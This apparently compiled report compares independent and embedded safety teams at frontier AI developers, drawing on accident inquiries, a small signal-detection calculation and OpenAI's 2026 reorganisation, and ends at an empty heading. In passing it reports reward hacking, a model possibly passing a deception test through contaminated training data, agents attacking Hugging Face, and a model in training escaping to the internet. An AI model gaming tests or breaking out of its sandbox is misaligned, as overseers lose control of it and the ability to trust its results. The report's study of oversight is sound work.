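# Which safety functions at frontier AI developers need independence and which benefit from embedding

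## What makes a safety function independent or embedded?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each employs people to keep those models from causing serious harm. Their work includes changing how a model learns, building filters, advising on launches and investigating failures. A safety function is a distinct piece of this work with its own output. An arrangement that suits one function may be wrong for another, so it helps to separate them before asking where in the company the people who do them should work and whom they should answer to.

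### From training to use

The functions are easiest to tell apart by following a model through the stages of its life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, OpenAI's own employees use it for practical work. During external deployment, customers use it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

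Alignment training research, which comes in at the start, works on training methods that make a model follow the intentions of its developers and users. Some of it happens inside reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. A model can learn to earn the score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI has added controls during this training to discourage reward hacking, deception and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The research produces a behaviour or a method for producing one, and the methods are unfinished. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its public description of how its models should behave. It conceded that current models do not yet fully match the description and said it was exploring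 new training methods, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Someone also has to find out what the model can do. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes a 2024 test in which Newton Cheng of Anthropic launched a thousand copies of an AI program and instructed them to break into a simulated computer or website and steal data. Results like these are of little use until someone compares them with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the developer sets in advance and at which it promises stronger safeguards.

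OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels. A High model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Critical model opens a new route to such harm, with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Both levels require safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also require them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had become the first to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is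 rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), so the 2025 text is a better guide to the design than to every current rule.

In that text, staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, since a refusal would hide what it can do. They put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report follows, covering the ways harm could come about, the protections against each, how well they work and what risk remains. SAG then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the decision and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), may reverse it. Risk assessment and release sign-off are therefore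 two steps of one function, carried out by different people. Some weigh the evidence, and others formally decide whether the model may be deployed, inside the company or to the public. OpenAI describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as a holistic judgement on all the available evidence, which leaves room for both good sense and wishful thinking.

Misuse safeguards are the filters, monitoring, access limits and account enforcement that stop people from using a model to do harm. OpenAI separates these from safeguards against a misaligned model, which causes harm of its own accord. The line between them is not always clear, because a refusal that withstands a user's tricks counts as protection against a malicious user, yet developers usually produce refusals through training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends testing the whole system, safeguards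 included, as well as the bare model in its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Assessors who follow that advice have to wait until the safeguard engineers have finished, often close to the launch date.

The remaining function is incident review, which means finding out what happened in a failure, why, and what must change. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, an incident may come to light through automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff judge its severity, response teams look for the root cause and contain the damage, and longer-term repairs follow. A retrospective on the lessons is optional. Incident review can begin at any stage, including before release, and its findings may send the work back to training. In the best-known case of 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing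 in July. On 20 September a model still in training exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

### What independence consists of

Independence is freedom from control by the people whose schedule or revenue a safety judgement affects. That can sound like a yes-or-no matter. It is really a bundle of properties, and a team can hold some without the rest:

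- Reporting line: who directs the team and hears its findings.
- Pay and budget: who sets salaries, promotions, headcount and computing time.
- Access to evidence: what the team can see without asking a favour of those it judges.
- Power to stop work: whether its objection halts anything.
- Right to publish: whether outsiders learn of a finding the company dislikes.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) uses a similar set of conditions. In its 2020 account, an internal auditor's independence rests on accountability to the board, unfettered access to people, resources and data, and freedom from interference. The board hires and fires the head of audit and approves the audit plan and its resources. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's conditions for outside evaluators are expertise, economic and operational independence, sufficient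 access (including to how Anthropic trained its models) and freedom to publish. Expertise is not a kind of independence, but an evaluator without it would have little use for the other conditions.

Neither list includes the power to stop work. For auditors the omission is deliberate, because the IIA holds that they protect their independence by staying out of management's decisions. A team that can halt a training run is, to that extent, helping to run it, and may later have to judge its own decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes commitments by developers to stop development if worrying capabilities appear before the protections are ready, but such commitments don't settle who has the power to stop it.

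Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring rules from August 2026. Automated monitors send likely violations of critical security boundaries to safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They don't have to prove a violation before pausing, but the research teams are among those who decide whether an alert is false. OpenAI has since built a central control that can cut off a research workload's further model output within 35 seconds of a stop order, IT之家 reports. This makes stopping fast but doesn't make the person who gives the order independent.

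A team can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose a developer gives its testing team a separate floor, a reporting line to the board and a budget that product managers cannot touch. The team receives the finished model and asks it 500 questions designed to reveal whether it would deceive its operators. The model answers every one honestly, and the team reports low risk. But the team cannot see the training data, which contains hundreds of near-copies of those questions with honest answers attached, so the model may only have learned to pass the test. An engineer on the training team could have quickly pointed this out. The board is also likely to trust the mistaken report more because the team is separate.

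In practice, too, outside evaluators differ a good deal in what they may see and publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes two arrangements at Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has six staff with Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions. At OpenAI, the evaluator Apollo Research can see relevant training data and talk to researchers. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently.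 In all three cases, the developer still chooses who evaluates it.

### What embedding consists of

Embedding means placing safety staff inside the research or product team whose work they help to make safe. It, too, comes in parts.

Sharing a workplace, including desks, chat channels and code, mainly helps the safety engineer learn things that people mention in conversation but never put in a report. A shared schedule lets the team plan safety work alongside everything else, early enough to change a design, but it also gives the safety engineer the team's deadline. A shared manager can quickly settle disagreements between caution and speed, but also decides whether the safety engineer gets promoted. Shared targets can give the safety engineer a reason to favor launching on time, or give product engineers a reason to work on safety if the targets include how often attackers get past the filters.

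Someone can therefore work alongside a team without reporting to its manager. METR's six staff at Anthropic work this way, and Infobae notes that Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The IIA likewise says of auditors that "independence does not imply isolation". *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models (2025)* advises developers to separate the management of AI development from the management of AI testing, which a company could do even if its testers and developers sat next to each other.

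The reverse combination, in which a team is physically separate but lacks an independent reporting line, deserves more suspicion than it gets. A safety team in another building whose head reports to the executive in charge of launches is as vulnerable to internal pressure as an embedded team, even though it looks independent. It is also as distant from the developers' work as an outside body.

Where safety staff sit can still affect their independence. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, relays a criticism from banking that risk staff who work too close to profit-seekers can take on their appetite for risk. A separate reporting line protects a person's salary, but it does much less to counter the wish to get on with the people at the next desk.

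### The three lines model

Auditors and regulators have a standard way of dividing these roles, called the three lines model. The first line makes the product, owns its risks and manages them from day to day. The second line oversees and challenges the first, using specialist knowledge. The third line, internal audit, checks both and answers to the board. The model's popularity rose sharply after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries in which 75% said their organizations followed it.

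The IIA's *Statements of Position* replaced the 2020 version in July 2026, but kept its core structure, according to Mims (2026) in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. In the 2020 text, the lines are roles rather than departments, so one team, or even one person, may be both owner and overseer. In the same text, the IIA insisted that overseers are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines, because their advice forms part of management's decisions.

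Alignment training research belongs with the owners because it shapes the product. Most work on misuse safeguards does too, although a person who sets the standard a filter must meet, or who attacks the filter to test it, is doing an overseer's job. Risk assessment belongs with the overseers. Release sign-off belongs with the managers who own the risk, under the board's supervision. Incident review involves both groups, since engineers who contain the damage are acting as owners and specialists who look for the cause are acting as overseers. If the cause was a test that the risk assessors skipped, however, the overseers would be investigating themselves, so the investigation would have to go to internal auditors (Schuett and others have proposed such a function for AI developers) or to outsiders. The IIA likewise holds that auditors should decline to vouch for activities they recently ran.

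The model sorts roles well, but it is much less clear whether it prevents accidents. Schuett found no high-quality studies of its effect on risk, only evidence about internal audit. One example is a survey of 37 audit heads at multinationals in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. That doesn't show that risk actually fell more. The criticisms he collects are more useful here, because some favor independence and others favor embedding. Overseers who sit too close to the business absorb its attitudes. But overseers also often lack the skill to challenge the owners, and may not realize they see only what the owners choose to show them.

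### Deadlines and distance

Two questions follow for each function: what does deadline pressure distort, and what does distance lose?

The pressure can distort safety work even if nobody gives a dishonest order. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Mint that without hard constraints "it is easy to do motivated reasoning" about cutting safety work short to stay in the race. The people under pressure can also see the drawbacks of caution. OpenAI's stricter security in 2026 brought significant costs and delays to its frontier research, according to Help Net Security. In a risk assessment, the distortion might be a small change of wording, from "we cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold" to "we found no clear evidence that it has". That change could greatly alter which safeguards the company owed, even with identical test results. In an incident review, a hurried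 investigator might fix the faulty network setting and never ask why nobody had checked it. Alignment researchers may settle for a quick patch that makes the bad behaviour disappear from the tests, and safeguard engineers may ship a filter with a known gap.

Distance from the teams that build a model causes different problems. A remote assessor may test the wrong version of the model, and a remote investigator may read a log without knowing which entries are normal. An alignment researcher who cannot alter the training run may be unable to try a good method. A safeguard engineer may build a filter that blocks attacks in a demonstration but is too slow for the product, so the product team switches it off.

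## What do accident inquiries say about where safety staff should sit?

Organizations in spaceflight, oil refining and nuclear propulsion had to decide where to put their safety staff long before AI developers did, and accident investigators have described in detail how some of those arrangements failed. In some accidents, the safety staff depended on people who had a schedule to meet, while in others the people vouching for a machine knew too little about it.

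### Five cases

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the space shuttle Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the damage, and NASA staff asked the US military to prepare to take them. Within 90 minutes, NASA withdrew the request on the instructions of Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission. She worried that turning the shuttle for the pictures would disrupt the schedule. A manager had told the engineers to show that the pictures were "mandatory", but they needed the pictures to show this. NASA's most senior safety official heard about the possible request and left the matter to the shuttle's managers. Columbia broke up on its return, and all seven crew died.

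The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the Shuttle Program controlled the schedule, the budget, the technical requirements and any waivers of those requirements. A waiver let the shuttle fly with a known hazard that NASA could not design out. NASA tracked 4,222 hazards that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than 36% of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The Program also bought its safety services from NASA's centres, so the safety experts relied on the people they oversaw for funding. The board wanted only a separate technical authority, funded by headquarters and not responsible for cost or schedule, to be able to grant waivers. Warwick, writing for FlightGlobal, quotes board member Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." At an AI developer, the equivalent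 of a waiver is a decision to release a model on schedule with a promised safeguard unfinished or a required test undone. By the board's reasoning, nobody responsible for the launch date should make that decision.

The inquiry into the loss of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, found a different weakness. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led it, criticized the use of consultants with little practical knowledge of the aircraft, in a passage that Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. BAE Systems, a defence contractor, wrote the first two parts, a Ministry of Defence team wrote the third, and the firm QinetiQ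 acted as independent adviser, according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE left 40% of the hazards marked "Open". The safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and missed the key dangers, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of flying behind it was "safe anyway", according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, lists routine outsourcing and a lack of input from operators among the faults of military safety cases, and recommends that they be "home-grown".

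The relevant AI function is risk assessment. An outside firm that writes a developer's safety case from design documents may describe a filter exactly as the designers intended and never learn that three large customers are exempt from it. Haddon-Cave also argued for independence, one of four principles in his *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. The British government responded to his review partly by forming the UK Military Aviation Authority to regulate military aviation. The Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) records that ministers accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. The Nimrod had an independent adviser in name, but not one who both knew the aircraft and did the job.

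Before an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180 at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, bad news about safety either did not reach senior leaders or had no effect when it did. BP often assessed risks at its refineries but concentrated on personal safety, such as preventing falls, and neglected process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials under control. Executives and the board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" process safety audits, the head of the US Chemical Safety Board said (Claims Journal, 2007). Her agency, which investigates chemical accidents but does not run or regulate refineries, also found that Texas City managers discouraged bad news and often investigated incidents poorly (Understanding Society, *The US Chemical Safety Board*, 2019). The agency called for BP's board to include a director with expertise in process safety, presumably because a board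 must understand the warnings it receives.

This applies most directly to incident review. If investigators report only to the manager of the team that failed, that manager decides whether anyone else hears about the failure. Investigators do not necessarily need to be far removed from the organization they investigate. Some of the Nimrod inquiry's staff were on loan from the Ministry of Defence, yet its report criticized ten named people from the ministry and the two companies, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

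BP strengthened its safety leadership after Texas City, but in 2010 the Deepwater Horizon accident killed 11 people. The company then created a central safety function and embedded its experts in refineries and exploration projects. The function's head reported to the chief executive, and it could audit operations and intervene in them, according to BP's *Dudley Sets Up New Safety and Risk Unit and Signals Sweeping Changes* (2010). A spokesman told Claims Journal (2010) that the head's role was stronger than that of earlier safety chiefs because each business unit had a safety representative with power to intervene. Operating managers remained accountable for delivery, PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported, so they could not leave safety to others. An AI developer could similarly place the engineers who build its misuse safeguards in product teams but have them report to a central safety head.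 However, BP's announcement is evidence only of what the company intended, not of how well the arrangement worked.

Boeing's safety staff worked close to the engineering, but they were also Boeing employees. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers do certification work on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX, which went through this process, crashed twice in less than five months, and investigators tied both crashes to MCAS, a flight-control system. According to Claims Journal (2020), a government inspector general reported that Boeing had withheld key information about MCAS. The report also raised questions about undue pressure on the employees doing FAA work. In its preliminary findings, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) listed production pressure and these employees' "inherent conflicts of interest." The aircraft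 had met the requirements, but the committee's chairman said it was "not safe," according to Good Morning America.

The comparable task at an AI developer is deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. An engineer who helped train the model may be the best person to interpret an odd test result. But if the launch manager also decides her promotion, outsiders have reason to doubt her if she calls the result harmless. Adding a regulator does not remove the problem if the regulator relies on the same engineer. Whistleblowers later told the Senate Commerce Committee that FAA offices overseeing manufacturers were understaffed and that the risk of undue pressure continued.

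US Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, is the only success story among these cases. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used it as a benchmark for NASA and reported that, by 2003, the Navy had more than 5,500 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. An independent division of Naval Reactors set the limits within which the fleet ran its ships day to day. Key headquarters staff regularly took posts in the field to stay familiar with operations and maintenance. Contractors dealt with headquarters and its representatives but were expected to base their recommendations on technical need, regardless of what headquarters preferred. The director served at least eight years, long enough to outlast most deadlines. Naval Reactors also made the technical experts themselves responsible for safety, rather than leaving it to a separate oversight group.

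AI developers could apply this structure to misuse safeguards. A central group would decide what attacks a filter must withstand, and engineers in each product team would build the filter. Members of the central group would regularly rotate through the product teams so that they don't set standards no working filter could meet. It is hard to say how much of the Navy's record comes from this structure, since the investigators also credited reactor design and relentless training.

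### Four tests

The cases suggest four questions to ask about any safety function:

1. Does it judge someone else's work?
2. Does it depend on hands-on knowledge?
3. Can an error be reversed?
4. Does a deadline fall on the person judging?

Safety staff who judge other people's work need protection from those people. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, one official advised the Shuttle Program on safety and also ran a pre-launch safety review, so he had to independently assess his own activities. An engineer building a filter at an AI developer needs less protection because she isn't judging anyone else's work. But if she declares her filter good enough for launch, she is judging her own work, and someone else should check that claim.

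Hands-on knowledge is the main reason to embed safety staff. After foam struck the space shuttle Columbia, engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for. Boeing had recently moved the work to Houston, and nobody there asked for help from the engineers in California who knew the model best. A safety officer paid independently of the shuttle program but unfamiliar with Crater would probably have missed the problem too. Even the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the inquiry that argued hardest for independence, criticized NASA for separating system safety engineering from mainstream engineering, which left safety engineering too weak to affect design.

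The harder an error is to reverse, the more authority a reviewer needs to stop it beforehand. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies, so an independent person should be able to stop publication. But if a filter blocks too many harmless questions, an engineer may be able to loosen it the same afternoon, and a committee would mostly add delay. People can badly misjudge whether an error is reversible. Shuttle managers saw foam damage as something to repair after landing, which assumed that the damage would not prevent the shuttle from landing.

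A deadline matters most when the person making the judgement has to meet it. Someone investigating last year's incident may judge a colleague's work without any launch depending on the answer. A manager who must decide by Friday, and has promised customers a product on Monday, is under schedule pressure even if she is entirely honest. The shuttle investigators thought cost and schedule pressures could influence safety discussions "easily and unintentionally". The remedy is to let the date move or give the decision to somebody whose work doesn't depend on the deadline.

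The same task can call for both independence and embedding. Assessing the foam strike called for independence because it meant judging whether a mission was safe, under time pressure, when an error could not be undone. But it also required detailed knowledge of foam, tiles and Crater, which favors embedding. In such cases, a developer can have the people closest to the work gather the evidence and someone outside their management make the decision. Alternatively, it can do as BP planned and place the decision-maker on site but have her report elsewhere.

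### Pressure and evidence in numbers

A small calculation helps separate what independence fixes from what embedding fixes. It uses signal detection theory, which deals with telling two groups apart using an imperfect measurement. The parameters are invented for illustration.

Suppose assessors give each model a danger score and stop any model that scores above a cutoff. Safe models score 0 on average and unsafe ones 2, and the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The distributions overlap, so every cutoff leads to some mistakes. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, a cutoff c passes Φ(c − 2) of the unsafe models and stops 1 − Φ(c) of the safe ones.

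A neutral assessor puts the cutoff halfway between the averages, at 1. She misses Φ(−1), or 15.9%, of unsafe models and wrongly stops 15.9% of safe ones. If a launch is due and she wants stronger proof of danger before she objects, her cutoff moves to 1.5. She then misses 30.9% of unsafe models, almost twice as many, and wrongly stops 6.7% of safe ones. Similarly, NASA made engineers prove that they needed pictures of Columbia's wing, asking for proof of danger when it should have asked for proof of safety.

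An outsider feels no such pressure but sees less. For her, unsafe models score only 1 on average, following N(1,1), so they are much harder to tell from safe ones. With a neutral cutoff of 0.5, she also misses 30.9% of unsafe models and wrongly stops 30.9% of safe ones. The table adds an outsider under pressure, whose cutoff is half a point higher.

| Assessor | Average score of unsafe models | Cutoff | Unsafe models missed | Safe models wrongly stopped |
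|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence, no pressure | 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Good evidence, deadline pressure | 2 | 1.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| Poorer evidence, no pressure | 1 | 0.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Poorer evidence, deadline pressure | 1 | 1 | 50.0% | 15.9% |

Independence corrects the assessor's cutoff, while embedding improves her evidence. A developer that replaced its pressured insider with the unpressured outsider would miss as many unsafe models and wrongly stop more than four times as many safe ones. Freeing the insider from pressure or giving the outsider the insider's access would work much better. The assessor in the last row, a pressured outsider, misses half of the unsafe models.

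The outsider could try to make up for poorer evidence by being stricter. To miss only 15.9% of unsafe models, she would have to lower her cutoff to 0, and she would then stop half of the safe ones. Managers would soon notice the needless delays and would probably start to overrule her. But managers rarely see the pressured insider delay a safe model, and they may not find out that she approved an unsafe one until it does harm, so her record can look excellent for quite a while.

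A "neutral" cutoff, halfway between the averages for safe and unsafe models, also depends on a judgment about how bad each mistake is. If safe and unsafe models are equally common, that cutoff is best only if the two mistakes are equally bad. If one model in ten is unsafe, it is best only if releasing an unsafe model is nine times as bad as stopping a safe one. Given the deaths and damage that developers' frameworks describe, many people would set the ratio far higher and the cutoff lower. Someone whose bonus depends on the launch is poorly placed to make that judgment.

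In real organizations, the cutoff and the evidence also affect each other. NASA's managers raised the level of proof they wanted and, by cancelling the photographs, made the evidence worse. Embedding can also make the cutoff worse if safety staff come to accept as much risk as the colleagues they sit with. A developer therefore cannot use the calculation to decide how much independence or embedding its safety staff need. But the calculation does provide a useful first question about a bad safety decision, which is whether the people who made it lacked the facts or had them and wanted too much proof.

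### Objections to the comparison

Each accident inquiry studies one disaster, and its investigators already know the outcome, so almost any arrangement of the safety staff can look like a cause. Managers often turn down requests like the one for photographs of Columbia, usually without consequences, and nobody writes a report about those refusals.

In NASA's case, though, people had made the diagnosis before the accident. In 1999, a review team concluded that the agency's safety organization was not sufficiently independent. In 2002, a task force found that NASA had no truly independent safety function with authority to halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed giving such a function one of three "keys" for certifying a launch, so that it could stop any flight. The same weaknesses turn up in other industries. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports that the Nimrod review drew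 parallels with the losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia, with Texas City and with the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. These parallels make coincidence less likely, although the comparison includes only disasters.

Comparisons that include successes are scarcer. The best among these sources concerns the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research centre that checks whether US Air Force rockets are ready to launch. It has its own laboratories and engineers, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described it as free of schedule and cost pressure. The board reported that 2.9% of the launches the corporation checked had failed, against 14.6% of commercial launches. The figures come from a briefing at one of the corporation's own forums, and military and commercial launches may have differed in other ways, such as the age of the rockets or the money spent on each. Still,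 the comparison covers more than one launch, and the corporation had both independence and first-rate evidence, like the assessor in the table's top row.

AI also lacks settled engineering standards. An independent authority over submarine reactors can enforce limits based on decades of physics and operating experience. Nobody can yet specify which test results would prove a model safe, so an independent authority at an AI developer might have to rely mostly on its own opinions.

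The lack of settled standards in AI is a fair objection to copying Naval Reactors wholesale, but it doesn't make independence less important. Vague rules leave more to the assessor's judgment, so deadline pressure can affect the result more. Assessors also need more hands-on knowledge because they can't look up the right test. Written standards didn't save Columbia either. NASA required that no debris strike the shuttle, but foam had hit it so often over 22 years that managers came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. An authority in a young field may keep enforcing a bad test long after engineers have learned better. Naval Reactors records the reasons behind every technical requirement, and an AI developer that did the same could more easily tell when a requirement no longer served its purpose.

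AI developers may release new models within weeks of each other, whereas the shuttle investigation took seven months and the Nimrod safety case nearly four years. Customers might already be using a model's successor before a careful outside review of the model is finished.

But some of the worst decisions in these cases were made quickly. NASA made and cancelled its request for photographs of Columbia within 90 minutes. A safety official could have objected in that time, but only one who was already in place, knew the shuttle and had clear authority to intervene. The Aerospace Corporation gets to know a rocket by starting its checks while engineers are still setting the design requirements, and it continues them until after the flight. An AI developer could likewise let its assessors follow a model from early in training, so that they have only the latest changes to examine in the final week.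 One benefit of frequent releases is that assessors find out sooner whether their past judgements were right.

Some evidence takes time to gather, however early the assessors start. Testing how a model behaves over a month of continuous use takes a month. A developer that launches two weeks into such a test has waived the rest of it, and should record who approved the waiver and why.

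## Where do safety teams sit at the main AI developers?

Outsiders learn how a developer organizes its safety staff mostly from memos that reach journalists, statements by spokespeople and the job titles of people who leave. Since 2024, enough of all three has come out of OpenAI to reconstruct most of its organization chart. That material doesn't cover Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, which may organize the same work quite differently. Outsiders can't tell from METR's access at Anthropic, for instance, whom the company's own risk assessors report to.

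### OpenAI's reporting lines in late 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the change to staff in a memo seen by Maxwell Zeff of Wired. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research who already led alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, an article critical of the change. The article comes from a small newsletter and is weaker evidence than the memo, but Chen's announcement of Glaese's promotion is consistent with its claim.

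Safety Systems, the group that Jain took over, has more than one function. In December 2023, its job was to prevent misuse of OpenAI's existing models, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*. Johannes Heidecke, who headed it from 2024 until July 2026, also worked on alignment methods and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. In August 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

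| Safety function | Who runs it | Who oversees them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training research | Mia Glaese | Mark Chen | Zeff for her job, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* for her reporting line |
| Misuse safeguards | Saachi Jain, through Safety Systems | Mia Glaese | Zeff for her job, Kommersant for the group's task in 2023 |
| Risk assessment | Separate leaders for each kind of risk | Saachi Jain | OpenAI's statement to TNW |
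| Release sign-off | OpenAI's leadership, advised by SAG | The board's SSC | OpenAI's 2025 framework, which it has been rewriting |

The table has no row for incident review because neither OpenAI's August statement nor the passages Zeff quotes from the memo assign that work to anyone.

The safety staff in the first three rows all report up to Chen, whose researchers build the models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, leads the product teams and in July took on bringing products to market. Safety staff therefore share a boss with the people who train the models but not with the people who sell them. This probably protects them somewhat from sales targets, but much less from pressure to finish a model on time.

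### Three teams that OpenAI dissolved

OpenAI used to have more separate teams. In 2023 it announced Superalignment, a team that worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

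Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit that April, later told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and that only about 16 remained. This is one former employee's count. He described people "individually giving up", so a reorganization may have resulted from the departures as much as it caused them.

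OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and moved its members into other departments. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. He resigned, saying that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, reports that limits on what he could publish were among his reasons for leaving. Although the team had its own name and leader, he felt he lacked the right to publish, which is one of the properties of independence.

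OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the original report, describes a team of seven that promoted OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. OpenAI moved the seven to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". TNW calls the team Superalignment's successor, but technical alignment doesn't seem to have been its main job, so its closure is poor evidence about that work.

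Critics often list these closures together, but the lists vary. TNW's July article includes Mission Alignment, while its August article replaces it with Preparedness. Counting closed teams also obscures differences in their work. Closing Superalignment broke up a research programme, whereas closing AGI Readiness removed people whose job was to say whether the company was ready. That job depends more on independence because it involves judging colleagues.

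### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

OpenAI created the Preparedness team in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. In mid-August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded it at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams took over separate subjects, such as biological risk and cybersecurity, and OpenAI called the change "streamlining".

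An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company gave the same statement to ETV Bharat, which quoted it in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). TNW added the denial to its article, admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

Neither side disputes that OpenAI has divided the work by subject among senior people. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness, reportedly moved to studying the implications of AI systems that improve themselves, and the denial doesn't contradict this. It isn't clear whether anyone lost a job. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* refers to "staff cuts", but TNW found that nobody appeared to have been laid off.

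The disagreement is partly about what counts as a team. If a team is a set of people who do a certain kind of work, OpenAI may well be right that Preparedness still exists. If it also needs a leader with no other job, the public evidence favors the Financial Times's account. In its statement, OpenAI mentions leaders for three subjects and the person they all report to, but no head of Preparedness. This omission suggests that the post is vacant but doesn't prove it.

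The work had also been split up before. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams shared it, with some working on capabilities, some on evaluations and some on safeguards. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had just stepped down as head of Preparedness after about eight months to become, in his own description, an intern on a healthcare team. His predecessor, Aleksander Madry, had led the team from 2023 until OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning in mid-2024. Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February 2026 and led the team for about five months.

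The director of Naval Reactors has a standard eight-year term, but a leader who stays for five months cannot outlast many deadlines. The chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) also has a short term, of one year. OpenAI told Obsolete that this balances continuity with fresh perspectives, but the chair may also judge someone's model and soon afterwards work for that person.

### Who left, and what they did

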